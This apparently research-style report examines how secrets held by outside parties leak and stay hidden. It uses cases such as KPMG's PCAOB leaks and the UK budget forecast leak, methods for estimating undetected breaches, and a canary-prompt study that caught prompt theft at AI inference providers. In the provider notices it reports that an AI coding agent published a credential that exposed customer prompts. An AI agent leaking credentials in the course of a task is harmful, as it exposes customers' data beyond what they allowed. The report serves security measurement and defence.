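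The owner of the secret did not notice the loss in any of the four cases. The PCAOB learned of it from KPMG, the New York Fed from Goldman, and the Treasury depended on another agency. If the allegations are true, Lendlease and Optus had no way to know what their auditor was showing to other companies. An AI auditor is in a similar position if its questions leak to a developer, because the people best placed to see the misuse work for the developer.

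People who learn of a breach don't always report it. The two partners who raised the alarm in the American cases were outside the schemes and recognised something odd in a single message. At PwC, dozens of people received the emails, but the firm reported no breach to the Tax Practitioners Board. At KPMG, nobody reported the sharing of exam answers to the ethics hotline before the firm began to investigate, although staff at every level had sent each other answers to compulsory tests. Some had also altered the web link to an exam so that they could pass with less than 25% of the answers right. One senior partner answered "no" when asked in writing whether he had sent or received answers, although he had received them seven times and sent them three times in the previous eight months. Some clients ask outside holders to sign a yearly statement that they have kept every secret, but such a statement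 is reliable only if the signer is honest.

### Why known cases cannot give a rate

The cases came to light partly because the people involved were careless. Bansal emailed a stolen document to someone who didn't know about the scheme, and Sweet warned too many partners. If Middendorf had shared the 2016 list with only a few close colleagues, the PCAOB might still believe that KPMG's bank audits had improved that year. Outsiders have fewer chances to discover quiet misuse by one or two people, so the known cases will overrepresent schemes that involved many people.

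Court records don't cover inspectors who kept their secrets, so calculating a breach rate from the KPMG case would require knowing how many people had access to inspection plans, and for how long. If 500 people at the PCAOB had access over two years (an invented figure), the three who leaked would represent a breach rate of 0.3% per person per year. Yet KPMG received confidential information about the board's plans for 2015, 2016 and 2017, so for that firm secrecy failed in all three inspection cycles. Because a single leak can expose the whole list, a workforce can fail to protect a list that hundreds of people can read even if almost all of them are trustworthy.

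Neither figure would apply to other regulators, since the case is in the sample only because the secrecy failed. The documents are better evidence of how breaches happen. They show, for instance, that leaks can recur despite a strong legal duty, and that the recipients may include senior people whose job is to check others' work.

### Do heavier penalties mean fewer breaches?

The dates of the American cases allow a crude test of whether a large, public penalty prevents further leaks. New York fined Goldman $50 million on 28 October 2015, and Bansal pleaded guilty a week later. Wada read out his first list on 28 March 2016, five months after the fine. The Federal Reserve Board fined Goldman a further $36.3 million in August 2016, and Wada supplied a new list in January 2017. Several of the people who used those lists specialised in banking, so they had probably heard of the Goldman case,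 but they used the lists anyway. The case may have deterred others, and there would be no record of that, so the dates show only that one such penalty is not enough to deter everyone.

Later events at Goldman are even less informative. Federal Reserve Board (2019) announced an order against another former Goldman employee for mishandling supervisory information, but the announcement does not give the date of the conduct, which may have come before the fines.

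Longer sentences may have little value as a deterrent because people who expect to get away with something may give little thought to the punishment. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 5% chance of being caught and that the sentence would be nine months. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 9, or about two weeks in prison. Raising the chance of being caught to 50% would increase the expected penalty to four and a half months. If the chance stayed at 5%, the sentence would have to be seven and a half years to have the same effect. Research on ordinary crime generally finds that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, although accountants and bank examiners are not typical of the offenders in those studies.

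The largest fines also fell on employers, while much of the benefit went to individuals as jobs, approval and pay. Goldman paid $86.3 million in all, and Bansal paid $5,000. Fining the firm may still help prevent breaches indirectly, by giving it a reason to watch its staff. The Federal Reserve Board's order required Goldman to monitor internal email for misuse of supervisory information and to train staff at least once a year. If that prevented later breaches, it did so largely by making detection more likely.

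Threatened penalties can also turn out to be weaker than they look. The KPMG prosecutions relied on the wire fraud law, which protects property. In 2022 an appeals court held, in a different case, that advance knowledge of what an agency plans to do is not the government's property. Prosecutors then conceded that they had not proved the PCAOB's information was property either, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). Courts threw out all six defendants' convictions. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that Holder's were thrown out in March 2024, after she had finished her sentence. A private auditor's unpublished test questions may be easier to treat as property, since they cost money to write and have commercial value. A government institute's questions look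 more like the PCAOB's lists, and someone who leaked them might have a similar defence.

Severe penalties can also encourage people to hide what they have done. When KPMG investigated the exam cheating and ordered staff to preserve documents, one partner deleted text messages and urged a colleague to do the same. In the earlier illustration, four of 40 breaches became public. If heavier penalties made people half as likely to disclose a breach, only two would become public, and a legislature might wrongly conclude that its new law had halved the number of breaches. Regulators can partly offset this by being more lenient with those who come forward. The SEC took KPMG's self-reporting into account when it accepted the settlement.

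A proper test of the penalty's effect would compare similar holders of secrets under different penalties and measure their breaches in a way that didn't depend on confession or luck. None of these cases comes close to that, and their differences in country, type of secret and quality of monitoring would hide any effect of the penalty.

Lost business may worry firms more than the law does. PwC's legal sanctions in Australia amounted to training and progress reports, but the scandal led it to sell its government advisory business, which brought in a fifth of its revenue, for A$1. The Straits Times reports that new federal contracts for the Big Four fell from A$637 million in 2024 to A$348 million in 2025. It is doubtful that these losses deterred other firms from misconduct. The whistleblower at KPMG Australia complained a year after the PwC scandal became public, though the alleged conduct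 may be older.

A small AI auditor has more to lose from a leak than a Big Four firm. METR's study of internal models depended on access from four developers, and METR could lose all four after a serious leak. That risk gives METR a strong reason to be careful, but it would also give a less scrupulous auditor a strong reason to keep quiet about a breach that nobody else had noticed.

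## How do breaches come to light, and why do many stay hidden?

In the KPMG, Goldman Sachs and PwC cases, the owners of the secrets learned of their losses from somebody else, as victims of hacking often do. A holder may notice a breach through its own monitoring, or hear about it from an outsider, an employee or the thief. Otherwise the breach may stay hidden until the material appears in public or somebody reads old access logs. Even a holder that finds out can have strong reasons not to tell anyone.

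### Intrusions that somebody noticed

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for clients. In its 2025 investigations, victims first spotted the intruder themselves 52% of the time, up from 43% in 2024, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). An outside body warned them 34% of the time, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14%.

In ransomware cases, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, 44% of victims first learned of the breach from the attacker. Someone who steals secret test questions to help a rival developer has a strong reason to keep quiet, so the organization holding the questions has to rely on its own monitoring or a warning from outside.

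Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's entry and discovery. The median in Mandiant's cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. These workers have valid logins, so they resemble a dishonest employee of an auditor more than a ransomware gang. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to these two groups, which suggests that it came from a change in the mix of cases rather than from defenders becoming slower.

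Some intruders stay much longer. Those using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers a hidden way back into a network, went undetected for an average of 393 days, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90. A victim that keeps logs for 90 days and discovers the intruder after 393 has lost the records of roughly the first ten months, including how the intruder got in. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers install BRICKSTORM on network equipment that has little storage and can't run ordinary security software, so investigators often find few traces. In other breaches, the attackers delete the logs.

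Mandiant's 52% figure is based only on break-ins that somebody discovered and that the victim then hired Mandiant to investigate. It leaves out those nobody found and the minor ones that victims cleaned up without help, so it doesn't show what share of all intrusions monitoring catches. Suppose attackers broke into 1,000 organisations and only 100 of the break-ins came to light, 52 of them through the victim's own monitoring. Monitoring would have caught 5.2% of the intrusions, but the published share would still be 52%.

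The dwell times have the same limitation. If one intrusion went undiscovered for every two that Mandiant investigated, the median dwell time for all intrusions would equal the 75th percentile of the investigated cases. If one went undiscovered for every one investigated, half of all intrusions would never be found, and the 14-day median would be almost useless for estimating how long a typical intruder stays.

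IBM's yearly study of data breaches gives a much longer time. Its 2026 edition examined 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. They took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, six days longer than in the previous edition, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The 247 days include the time taken to stop a breach after somebody noticed it. The figure is also a mean, which a few very long cases can raise a lot. If victims found nine intrusions after 14 days and a tenth after 2,000, the median would be 14 days and the mean about 213.

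Breaches in which someone copied data to removable media, such as a USB stick, made up nearly 10% of IBM's cases and took 258 days. Brian Sweet similarly took the audit inspectors' files to KPMG on a personal hard drive. Thieves took intellectual property in 32% of the breaches IBM studied. But the breaches in its sample involved between 2,590 and 115,380 records each, so the theft of a few hundred test questions would fall below that range, even if it ruined the whole test.

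### Tips from people who know

Colleagues may notice an insider's breach that security software misses. The best figures on this come from fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people cheated the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

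The typical fraud had gone on for 12 months before anyone detected it. That may be longer than for most frauds, because the survey asked each examiner about the largest case they had investigated, and large frauds often take time to build up. ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2026) also says that examiners could describe only completed investigations in which they were reasonably sure who was responsible. The survey therefore leaves out everything that stayed hidden, as Mandiant's figures do.

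Leaks of secrets may go undetected for longer than frauds, partly because copying a file doesn't leave a gap in the accounts the way stealing money does. A defrauded employer also usually wants to hear about the fraud, but an employer may profit when an employee brings in someone else's secrets, as KPMG did from the inspection lists. A colleague who speaks up then risks annoying the people who benefited.

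Watching for suspicious behaviour is a poor substitute for tips. The warning signs in ACFE's *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026) include money troubles and living beyond one's means, but plenty of honest people have money troubles too. If five of an organisation's 1,000 employees are leaking secrets, and 84% of the leakers and 20% of the honest employees show at least one warning sign, the employer's list of suspects will contain about four leakers and 199 honest people. The 20% is made up; the survey covers only known fraudsters, so it doesn't show the real figure.

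### A budget forecast that leaked twice

A British case shows that the holder of confidential data can miss even its publication, which ought to be the easiest sign of a leak to notice. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent fiscal watchdog, publishes a forecast alongside each government budget. The forecast includes the effects of tax and spending decisions that the Chancellor, the finance minister, has not yet announced, so the OBR holds some of the Treasury's most sensitive secrets until the Chancellor finishes the budget speech.

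On 26 November 2025, a web developer uploaded the forecast to a part of the OBR's website where a setting in the download software let anyone with a file's exact address open it. Everyone involved thought that part of the site was private. The address was easy to guess because the previous year's file name ended in "Oct_2024" and the new one ended in "November_2025" (BBC, 2025).

*Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), an investigation by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, found that somebody had guessed the file's web address before the file existed. There were 534 of these early requests, the first from the previous afternoon. Of these, 520 came from four internet addresses and had the same unusual browser description. They arrived every 60 to 90 seconds for hours, so a program was very probably sending them. Someone using one of those four addresses obtained the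 forecast at 11:35, and Reuters began publishing its contents at 11:41. Two minutes later, a journalist from another news organisation alerted the OBR.

An inquiry for the OBR reported five days after the leak. The NCSC then checked the inquiry's findings against fuller logs, and the numbers changed a great deal.

| | First inquiry, December 2025 | NCSC, using fuller logs |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for the November file before it was available | 44, from seven addresses | 534, from ten addresses |
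| Successful downloads of the November file | 43 | At least 24,701 |
| Early accesses to the March 2025 forecast | 1 | 16 |
| Forecasts before March 2025 | Not examined in the time available | No logs left to examine |

The first inquiry had missed most of the downloads because they never reached the OBR's own web server. Most visitors received a copy from Cloudflare, which stores popular pages on computers around the world. Cloudflare worked for the OBR's hosting company, so the OBR had to ask that company for the logs. An AI auditor that stores material with a cloud provider could have the same difficulty, since the records that would show a breach may belong to one of the provider's own suppliers.

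The two download counts cover slightly different periods. The first inquiry counted until 12:07, when the developer renamed the file, and the fuller logs show 20,547 complete downloads by then. Cloudflare kept supplying copies for another four hours. But only 13 downloads took place before Reuters published its first alert, and two of those were automatic previews in messaging apps. If anyone gained an unfair advantage in the financial markets, it was probably one of the first few readers, so the total is a better measure of how fast the news spread than of the harm.

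The March 2025 forecast had leaked through the same flaw. The first inquiry found one early access, which it judged probably harmless, and signs that the request might have come from inside the government. The NCSC found 16 early accesses, all through one internet provider, and no strong evidence that a public body was involved. Three of these were WhatsApp previews, which suggests that somebody had sent the link in three separate messages.

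Reuters has since said publicly that it obtained the March forecast early. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) reproduces the alerts containing parts of the forecast that Reuters sent that day between 12:44 and 13:01. The Treasury found no evidence that its own staff, the OBR or other news organisations had noticed them. The Chancellor was speaking at the time, so people who saw the figures may have assumed that they came from the speech. The flaw that exposed the forecast stayed open for another eight months.

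Nobody can now tell whether earlier forecasts leaked. The NCSC found that the risky setting had probably been in place since at least January 2023, but logs were available for only the past 12 months. The OBR considers early access before 2025 less likely because its file addresses used to be harder to guess, but the October 2024 forecast already had a predictable name. If anyone at the OBR had noticed the Reuters alerts in March 2025, the OBR could have checked the logs for that forecast, which were then about five months old but had expired by November.

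The Treasury was also dealing with an ordinary leak from the same budget. On 13 November 2025, the Financial Times reported that the government had dropped a plan to raise income tax rates. The article itself revealed the leak, without any need for logs, but the Cabinet Office could not identify the source even after interviewing more than sixty officials, ministers and advisers. A conversation with a journalist leaves much less evidence than a download.

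### Why holders keep quiet

The OBR admitted its error 40 minutes after the first download, when the forecast was already widely available online. Its inquiry called the incident the "worst failure" in the watchdog's 15-year history, according to PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation*, and the OBR's chair resigned. A data holder that discovers a breach nobody else has noticed can avoid such embarrassment by not disclosing it.

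Many employers don't report proven frauds to the police. Examiners told the ACFE that victims had referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement. Among organisations that made no referral, 51% gave internal discipline as a reason and 35% cited fear of bad publicity. In these cases, an investigator had finished the work and was fairly confident of the culprit. Organisations are probably even less willing to report a suspicion they can't prove.

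Hacked companies seem to be most secretive about the worst attacks. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study by the accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne of attacks on American listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They compared attacks that companies disclosed promptly with attacks that companies kept quiet until an outsider discovered them. In the month after the news came out, share prices fell by an average of 0.72% for the disclosed attacks and 3.56% for the hidden ones. The hidden attacks were also more serious according to the companies' own estimates of the damage and an index based on the type and number of records stolen.

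The researchers estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. They reasoned that investors who suspect a silent company will already have marked down its shares, so disclosure helps the share price only if the real damage is smaller than the markdown. Disclosed attacks lowered share prices by 0.72% on average. If their damage was spread evenly between zero and some cut-off, the cut-off was twice the average, or 1.44%. Hidden attacks lowered share prices by 3.56% on average, so a suspicion with probability *p* lowers the price by *p* × 3.56%. This markdown equals the 1.44% cut-off when *p* is about 0.40.

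This calculation assumes that the fall in a company's share price reflects only the damage from the attack, but investors may also have been punishing the concealment. If so, the hidden attacks did less damage than the 3.56% fall suggests, and suspicion would have to be even stronger before managers disclosed. The study also omits attacks that no outsider discovered, which could have been milder or worse.

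The same researchers note that listed companies disclosed about 300 attacks over the period, while Verizon counted more than 20,000 breaches in the American private sector. These figures don't show what share of breaches companies concealed, because most private businesses have no outside shareholders to inform, and many of the breaches were probably too small to matter to investors. The share-price comparison is better evidence of concealment.

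Companies that hid attacks tended to have fewer financial analysts following them, weaker governance and a lower risk of lawsuits. A small AI auditor has no analysts following it and no share price to protect, but it could lose clients by disclosing a breach, so it has a similar reason to hide one. METR published its own incidents, the stolen key and the faulty transcript viewer, and did not find that anyone had taken sensitive material in either. This fits the pattern of milder breaches becoming public, although METR may have had nothing worse to report.

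### What notification laws leave out

Most breach-notification laws cover only personal data. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A contractor that handles such data for a client must tell the client without undue delay. American states have their own laws, which typically apply when someone obtains a person's name together with, say, a social security or bank account number.

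Secret test questions contain no personal data. If an intruder copied an auditor's payroll and its unpublished questions, the auditor might have to notify every employee about the payroll but have no statutory duty to tell anyone about the questions. It might also have no statutory duty to report the theft of a document describing how a developer trained its latest model. The developer would have to rely on a notice clause in its contract, which would help only if the auditor noticed the theft and honoured the clause.

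Disclosure rules that protect investors cover business secrets but apply only to some companies. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule giving listed companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack after they decide it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule doesn't cover a nonprofit such as METR, which has no shares. A listed developer might have to disclose a theft of its data from its auditor, but a few leaked test results would rarely be material to a company the size of Google.

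A clear legal duty appears to change how managers behave. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were inclined to trade on news of a cyberattack before disclosing it when disclosure depended more on their own judgement, and were less likely to do so when state law clearly required them to report attacks. Companies under different state laws may differ in other ways, so the law may not explain all of the difference.

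Notification laws can also give organisations that hold personal data a reason to keep good logs. Mandiant warns that an organisation with gaps in its logs may have to assume the worst and disclose a larger theft than took place. An auditor holding a client's test questions has the opposite incentive, because if the questions leak and it has no logs, it can truthfully tell the client that it has found no evidence of a leak.

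## How can the rate of undetected breaches be estimated?

An outside holder with no known breaches may have kept every secret, or may have lost some without anyone noticing. The simplest way to estimate the number of unseen breaches is to work backwards from the public record:

known breaches = true breaches × detection probability × reporting probability

The true number of breaches can be estimated by dividing the number of known breaches by the probability that a holder notices a breach times the probability that it discloses a breach it has noticed. For example, if three breaches are known from 1,000 audits, and holders notice half of their breaches and disclose half of those, the estimate is 3 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 12 breaches, or 1.2% of audits. If they notice one in ten and disclose 30% of those, the estimate is 3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3) = 100 breaches, or 10% of audits. The number of known breaches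 alone isn't enough to choose between these estimates.

Chance widens the range further. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the first pair of probabilities is compatible with 2.5 to 35 true breaches per 1,000 audits, and the second pair with 21 to 292.

The formula also assumes that every breach is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 50 noisy thefts, each with a 50% chance of becoming public, and 900 quiet ones, each with a 1% chance. The public would learn of about 25 noisy thefts and nine quiet ones. An analyst who studied those 34 cases might conclude that half of all breaches become public and estimate a total of 68, when the true number is 950. The cyberattacks that listed companies hid were more serious than those they disclosed, so such differences probably matter in practice.

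An organisation can estimate how often it detects one kind of breach by staging breaches of that kind. If a trusted employee copies restricted files 20 times and the security team notices four of the copies, the estimated detection rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 44%. This rate doesn't apply to other kinds of breach, since file monitoring would not have caught a leak by phone such as Jeffrey Wada's call to KPMG.

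Another approach, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, compares the results of two separate searches. Suppose log reviews uncover 20 breaches, tips from staff uncover 15, and five of these breaches are found both ways. Tips therefore found five of the 20 breaches in the logs, or 25%. If tips also find 25% of all breaches, the 15 they uncovered imply a total of 60. The two methods together found 30, so another 30 remain undetected. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to find the same flagrant breaches, and it leaves out any breach that neither method could ever find.

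### What a clean record can rule out

If each audit has a probability *p* of a breach, the chance of completing *n* audits without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the largest value that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time, which is about 3/*n*. An auditor with no breaches in 100 audits can therefore claim a breach rate below about 3%, provided it would have noticed any breach.

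With a detection probability *d*, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). If the auditor notices only 20% of its breaches, 100 clean audits rule out only rates above 15%. An auditor with a higher rate would have been lucky to show such a clean record, but this doesn't make 15% a likely rate. A client who relies on the auditor's public statements must also allow for concealment. If the auditor would disclose only half of the breaches it noticed, the client's bound is 30%.

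These bounds are nearly useless for a small auditor. An auditor that had a breach in each of ten audits, and a 20% chance of noticing each one, would still have an 11% chance of a clean record. Lowering the bound to 1% at the same detection probability would take 1,500 clean audits, or 150 years at ten audits a year. With perfect detection it would take 300, so better monitoring can do more for a young organisation's credibility than a longer track record.

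The detection probability is uncertain. In the example of the 20 staged breaches, its interval is 6% to 44%, so the 15% bound could be anywhere from about 7% to about 50%. The calculation also assumes that audits are independent, so METR's study of four developers' models should probably count as closer to one audit than four.

### Modelling breaches and their discovery together

With a large set of cases, statisticians can estimate the breach rate and the detection probability together, using a method called detection-controlled estimation. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed it for problems such as tax evasion, where examiners miss some of what taxpayers hide.

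The method uses two equations. One gives the probability of a breach, *F*, which depends on things that might cause breaches, such as commercial pressure. The other gives the probability of noticing a breach, *G*, which depends on factors such as the quality of monitoring. A case enters the records with probability *F* × *G*. The remaining probability, 1 − *F* × *G*, covers both the holders who kept the secret and those whose breach went unnoticed. The statistician looks for the equations for *F* and *G* that make the actual records most likely.

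Suppose the records of several thousand holders show these yearly breach rates:

| | Weak monitoring | Strong monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Holder also works for the client's rivals | 2% | 8% |
| Holder works for no rivals | 1% | 4% |

If monitoring affects only detection, the recorded breach rate is higher under strong monitoring because it catches four times as many breaches as weak monitoring, not because it causes them. Working for rivals doubles the recorded rate under both strong and weak monitoring, so it probably doubles the true rate.

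The table still doesn't give the true breach rates. If strong monitoring catches 80% of breaches, the true rates are 10% for holders that work for rivals and 5% for the rest. If it catches 40%, the rates are 20% and 10%. To estimate the true rates, the statistician needs a further assumption, such as that the best monitoring misses nothing or that the probabilities follow a particular mathematical curve. Different curves can fit the same records about equally well and imply very different numbers of hidden breaches.

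The method also needs something that changes the chance of detection without changing behaviour, which is hard to find. Strong monitoring may deter people from leaking. If it halved the number of breaches, the fourfold rise in recorded cases would mean that it caught eight times the share of breaches. Researchers who apply the method to insider trading, using prosecutions as the detected cases, face the same difficulty. A large jump in a share price attracts regulators, but it also makes trading on inside knowledge more profitable. A year in which the regulator had more investigators is more informative, unless traders knew about the extra staff and became careful.

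AI auditing has far too few recorded breaches for this method. Even in the imaginary table, an estimate would need hundreds of known breaches, spread across holders with different monitoring. The method might work for hospitals' contractors or law firms if somebody also collected records on those with no known breach.

### Traces left by use

People who use a secret sometimes leave evidence in public data, even when nobody sees them take it. For example, official figures on inflation or jobs move financial prices as soon as they are published. Anyone who knows a figure early can trade on it, and the trading pushes the price before the release in the same direction that the figure moves it afterwards.

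To look for signs of early knowledge, a researcher can check whether the price moved, in the half hour before each release, in the direction that the coming surprise would justify. The surprise is the difference between the published figure and the average forecast. Over 100 releases, the price should move the right way about 50 times if nobody has early knowledge. If it does so 65 times, luck is an unlikely explanation, since chance alone would produce 65 or more only about 0.2% of the time.

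The same numbers give a rough estimate of how many figures leaked. If a leak always moves the price the right way, and the price moves the right way half the time without a leak, the estimate is 30 leaks. Those 30 would produce 30 correct moves and the other 70 releases would produce 35, for a total of 65. The 95% interval is wide, from about 11 to 49 leaks. If a leak moves the price the right way only 75% of the time, because other trades sometimes outweigh it, the estimate doubles to 60.

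An early price move might come from a leak, or from skilled forecasters who worked out the figure from public data. A change in who sees the figures early can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose the government stops showing them to officials in advance, and the number of early price moves in the correct direction falls from 65 to 52. Leaks from officials then become the more likely cause, since the forecasters could still make their predictions. The evidence is stronger if the number stays the same over that period in a country that kept its rules.

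The two surprisingly good bank audits at KPMG were a similar trace of a breach. Such traces are easiest to find when the researcher already knows when to look and what an honest result would look like.

Leaks of secrets about AI models would show up in fewer places. If the odds on a prediction market regularly shifted just before METR published a result, somebody might be trading on inside knowledge. But these markets are often small, and there are few important results a year, so a researcher might have to wait a decade to collect 100 of them. If a rival developer quietly copied a training method, market prices would not show it.

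### Two million prompts with fake secrets

Planting secrets measures breaches more directly, because the person who planted them knows where each one went. A canary is a unique planted item, such as a fake password or web address, whose use shows that a person or program has seen the material around it.

From July to November 2026, security researcher HD Moore and his colleagues at Dragos, an industrial security company, sent nearly two million prompts containing canaries to widely used AI services. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that they found three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and disregard for settings meant to prevent storage.

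Most of the companies tested were inference providers, which run AI models on their own computers for paying customers. Many customers reach them through a router, such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many providers. Customers can ask for "zero data retention" (ZDR), which means that the provider should not routinely store a prompt or its answer after processing the request. A provider that accepts prompts on those terms is an outside holder, though its promise may be only a published policy or a setting on a website.

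Each prompt contained its own secrets, including web links, passwords and keys to accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and recorded all activity, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. No legitimate system had any reason to use the keys. Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, so when somebody tried a key, Dragos could look up the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

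That was not always enough to identify who had read the prompt, because a request may pass through several companies on its way to the model. To map the path, Dragos put a link to an image on its own server in each request, so that any system that fetched the image revealed its internet address and the time. It also sent slightly faulty requests, which exposed the chain because each company wrapped the next one's error message in its own. KBY Technologies reports that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and that several hundred included a system Dragos couldn't identify.

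### What the canaries caught

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing customers' prompts at three hosting providers. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. Dragos had evidence only from its own prompts, but the providers handled them alongside real customers' requests, which the attackers almost certainly copied too.

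In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, and the attackers tried some of them within hours. They searched the accounts for more passwords, tried to switch on AI models, and tried to create new users to keep their access. In all, the planted keys were used in tens of thousands of commands to AWS.

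The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Moore inferred that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, before they reached the models. If he is right, a customer's instruction not to store a prompt, known as zero data retention (ZDR), could not have helped, because the attackers copied the prompt before the provider could store it. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR setting.

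One attacker had apparently broken into two of the providers. Secrets that Dragos had sent to each of them were used together, almost at once, from a single rented server.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one online marketplace, sellers bid to run AI models and the cheapest bid gets the work. Some sellers switched on ordinary logging and read what customers sent. Moore found the source of these leaks by sending requests for the same model through different resellers, identical except for a secret unique to each, and watching which secrets turned up again. Someone on a home internet connection in France manually tried passwords from two of the prompts on Dragos's test servers. Customers might not have known they were using the marketplace, since the operator of one router was sending some of its traffic there without telling them. The operator told Dragos that this had stopped.

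A Chinese AI developer's systems opened links most often. Between July and October, they opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the developer's models, and in about two-thirds of the prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection". Dragos did not name the company in its report, but Moore later identified it to Reuters as MiniMax, according to ENTER.CO's *La IA china MiniMax abrió enlaces privados enviados en prompts*.

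Moore based the attribution on a comparison between MiniMax's own cloud and another company that ran a MiniMax model independently. When a request went to MiniMax's cloud, the links were opened repeatedly from an internet connection in Singapore, two or three days after Dragos sent them. This did not happen with the other company. If the model itself or some common software had caused the activity, it should have appeared in both cases.

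### How strong is each kind of evidence?

An opened link is weaker evidence than a stolen key, because software often opens links automatically. Messaging apps produced some of the early downloads in the British budget leak this way. Large American AI companies also came back to open links after receiving Dragos's prompts, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). An automatic visit shows that a system kept or passed on at least the link, but not that a person read the prompt.

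MiniMax gave such an explanation on 24 November, saying that its security monitoring had extracted links from some of the requests other companies forwarded to it, stored them in security logs and opened some automatically. It said it had switched this off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed, deleted the links, and found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Even on this account, MiniMax stored parts of requests that customers had marked ZDR.

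One incident is harder to explain as automatic scanning. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy of the whole link. KBY Technologies describes this as a copy of the full prompt, but it could also have been a security log that contained only complete links. According to ENTER.CO, MiniMax did not address the Feishu chat in its statement.

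Dragos also saw attempts to download private code that its prompts to MiniMax had mentioned. Moore said it was unclear who made the attempts or whether they obtained any code. He also found unusual activity linked to the Moscow region, but could not establish that anyone had opened the links from Russia. A canary can reveal a leak without identifying the person responsible, particularly when that person uses a rented server.

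The use of an AWS key is much better evidence of theft than the opening of a link. Security software might open a link to check whether it is dangerous, but it has no reason to create new users in somebody else's account. The passwords entered in France were also plainly typed by a person, not by security software.

### What the companies admitted

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. Each endpoint gives access to one model at one provider. The tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, and the company said it was adapting Dragos's method to run its own checks continuously.

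OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed, but it linked to security notices from Together AI, Phala and Novita. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies those companies as the three. But Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that nothing in the announcement connects the notices to the removals, and anoni.net found that OpenRouter had still not named the providers by 1 December. It is also unclear whether the removed providers are the three that Dragos found had been hacked.

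| Company | What it said had happened | Dates of the affected requests |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a password-like credential, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts | Mainly four days between 24 June and 14 July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that handled requests from OpenRouter | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself | 28 May to 11 November |
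| MiniMax | Its security system stored links from forwarded requests and opened some of them | Not given |

These notices matter because Dragos sells security products and has an interest in alarming results. Together AI's *Security event* confirms that the company had an incident involving prompts from June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the stolen samples contained five of the researchers' decoys. Phala's dates fit the late-October thefts, though Dragos has not confirmed the match. Novita's error lasted more than five months and shows how a prompt could go to a different company from the one the customer chose. None of the notices can confirm Dragos's totals, but they make it very unlikely that the findings were mainly false alarms.

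### From canaries to a breach rate

The two million prompts are a poor denominator because a customer's risk depended on which provider they used and when. The attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider while they were copying its traffic, so anyone who used that provider during that time was certain to lose their prompts. Customers of a secure provider had no risk. Dividing the couple of hundred stolen keys by two million prompts gives a rate of about one in 10,000, which is far too low for the first group and too high for the second.

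Calculating a breach rate for providers requires knowing how many separate providers Dragos tested. The 2,000 routes can't be used as that number, because many routes lead to the same company. If there were 50 providers (an invented figure), three breaches would be a rate of 6% over the five months, or about 14% a year. With 200 providers, the rates would be 1.5% and about 4%. The 95% interval for the 6% estimate is roughly 1% to 17%, and it should be wider because one attacker was apparently behind two of the breaches.

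Dragos needed many prompts because some thefts were brief. Suppose attackers copy a provider's traffic for six hours in a 30-day month. A prompt sent at a random time has a 0.8% chance of falling within those hours. A tester who sends 100 such prompts has a 57% chance of catching the theft, and one who sends 500 has a 98% chance. Dragos could therefore have missed a similar breach at any provider that received few prompts.

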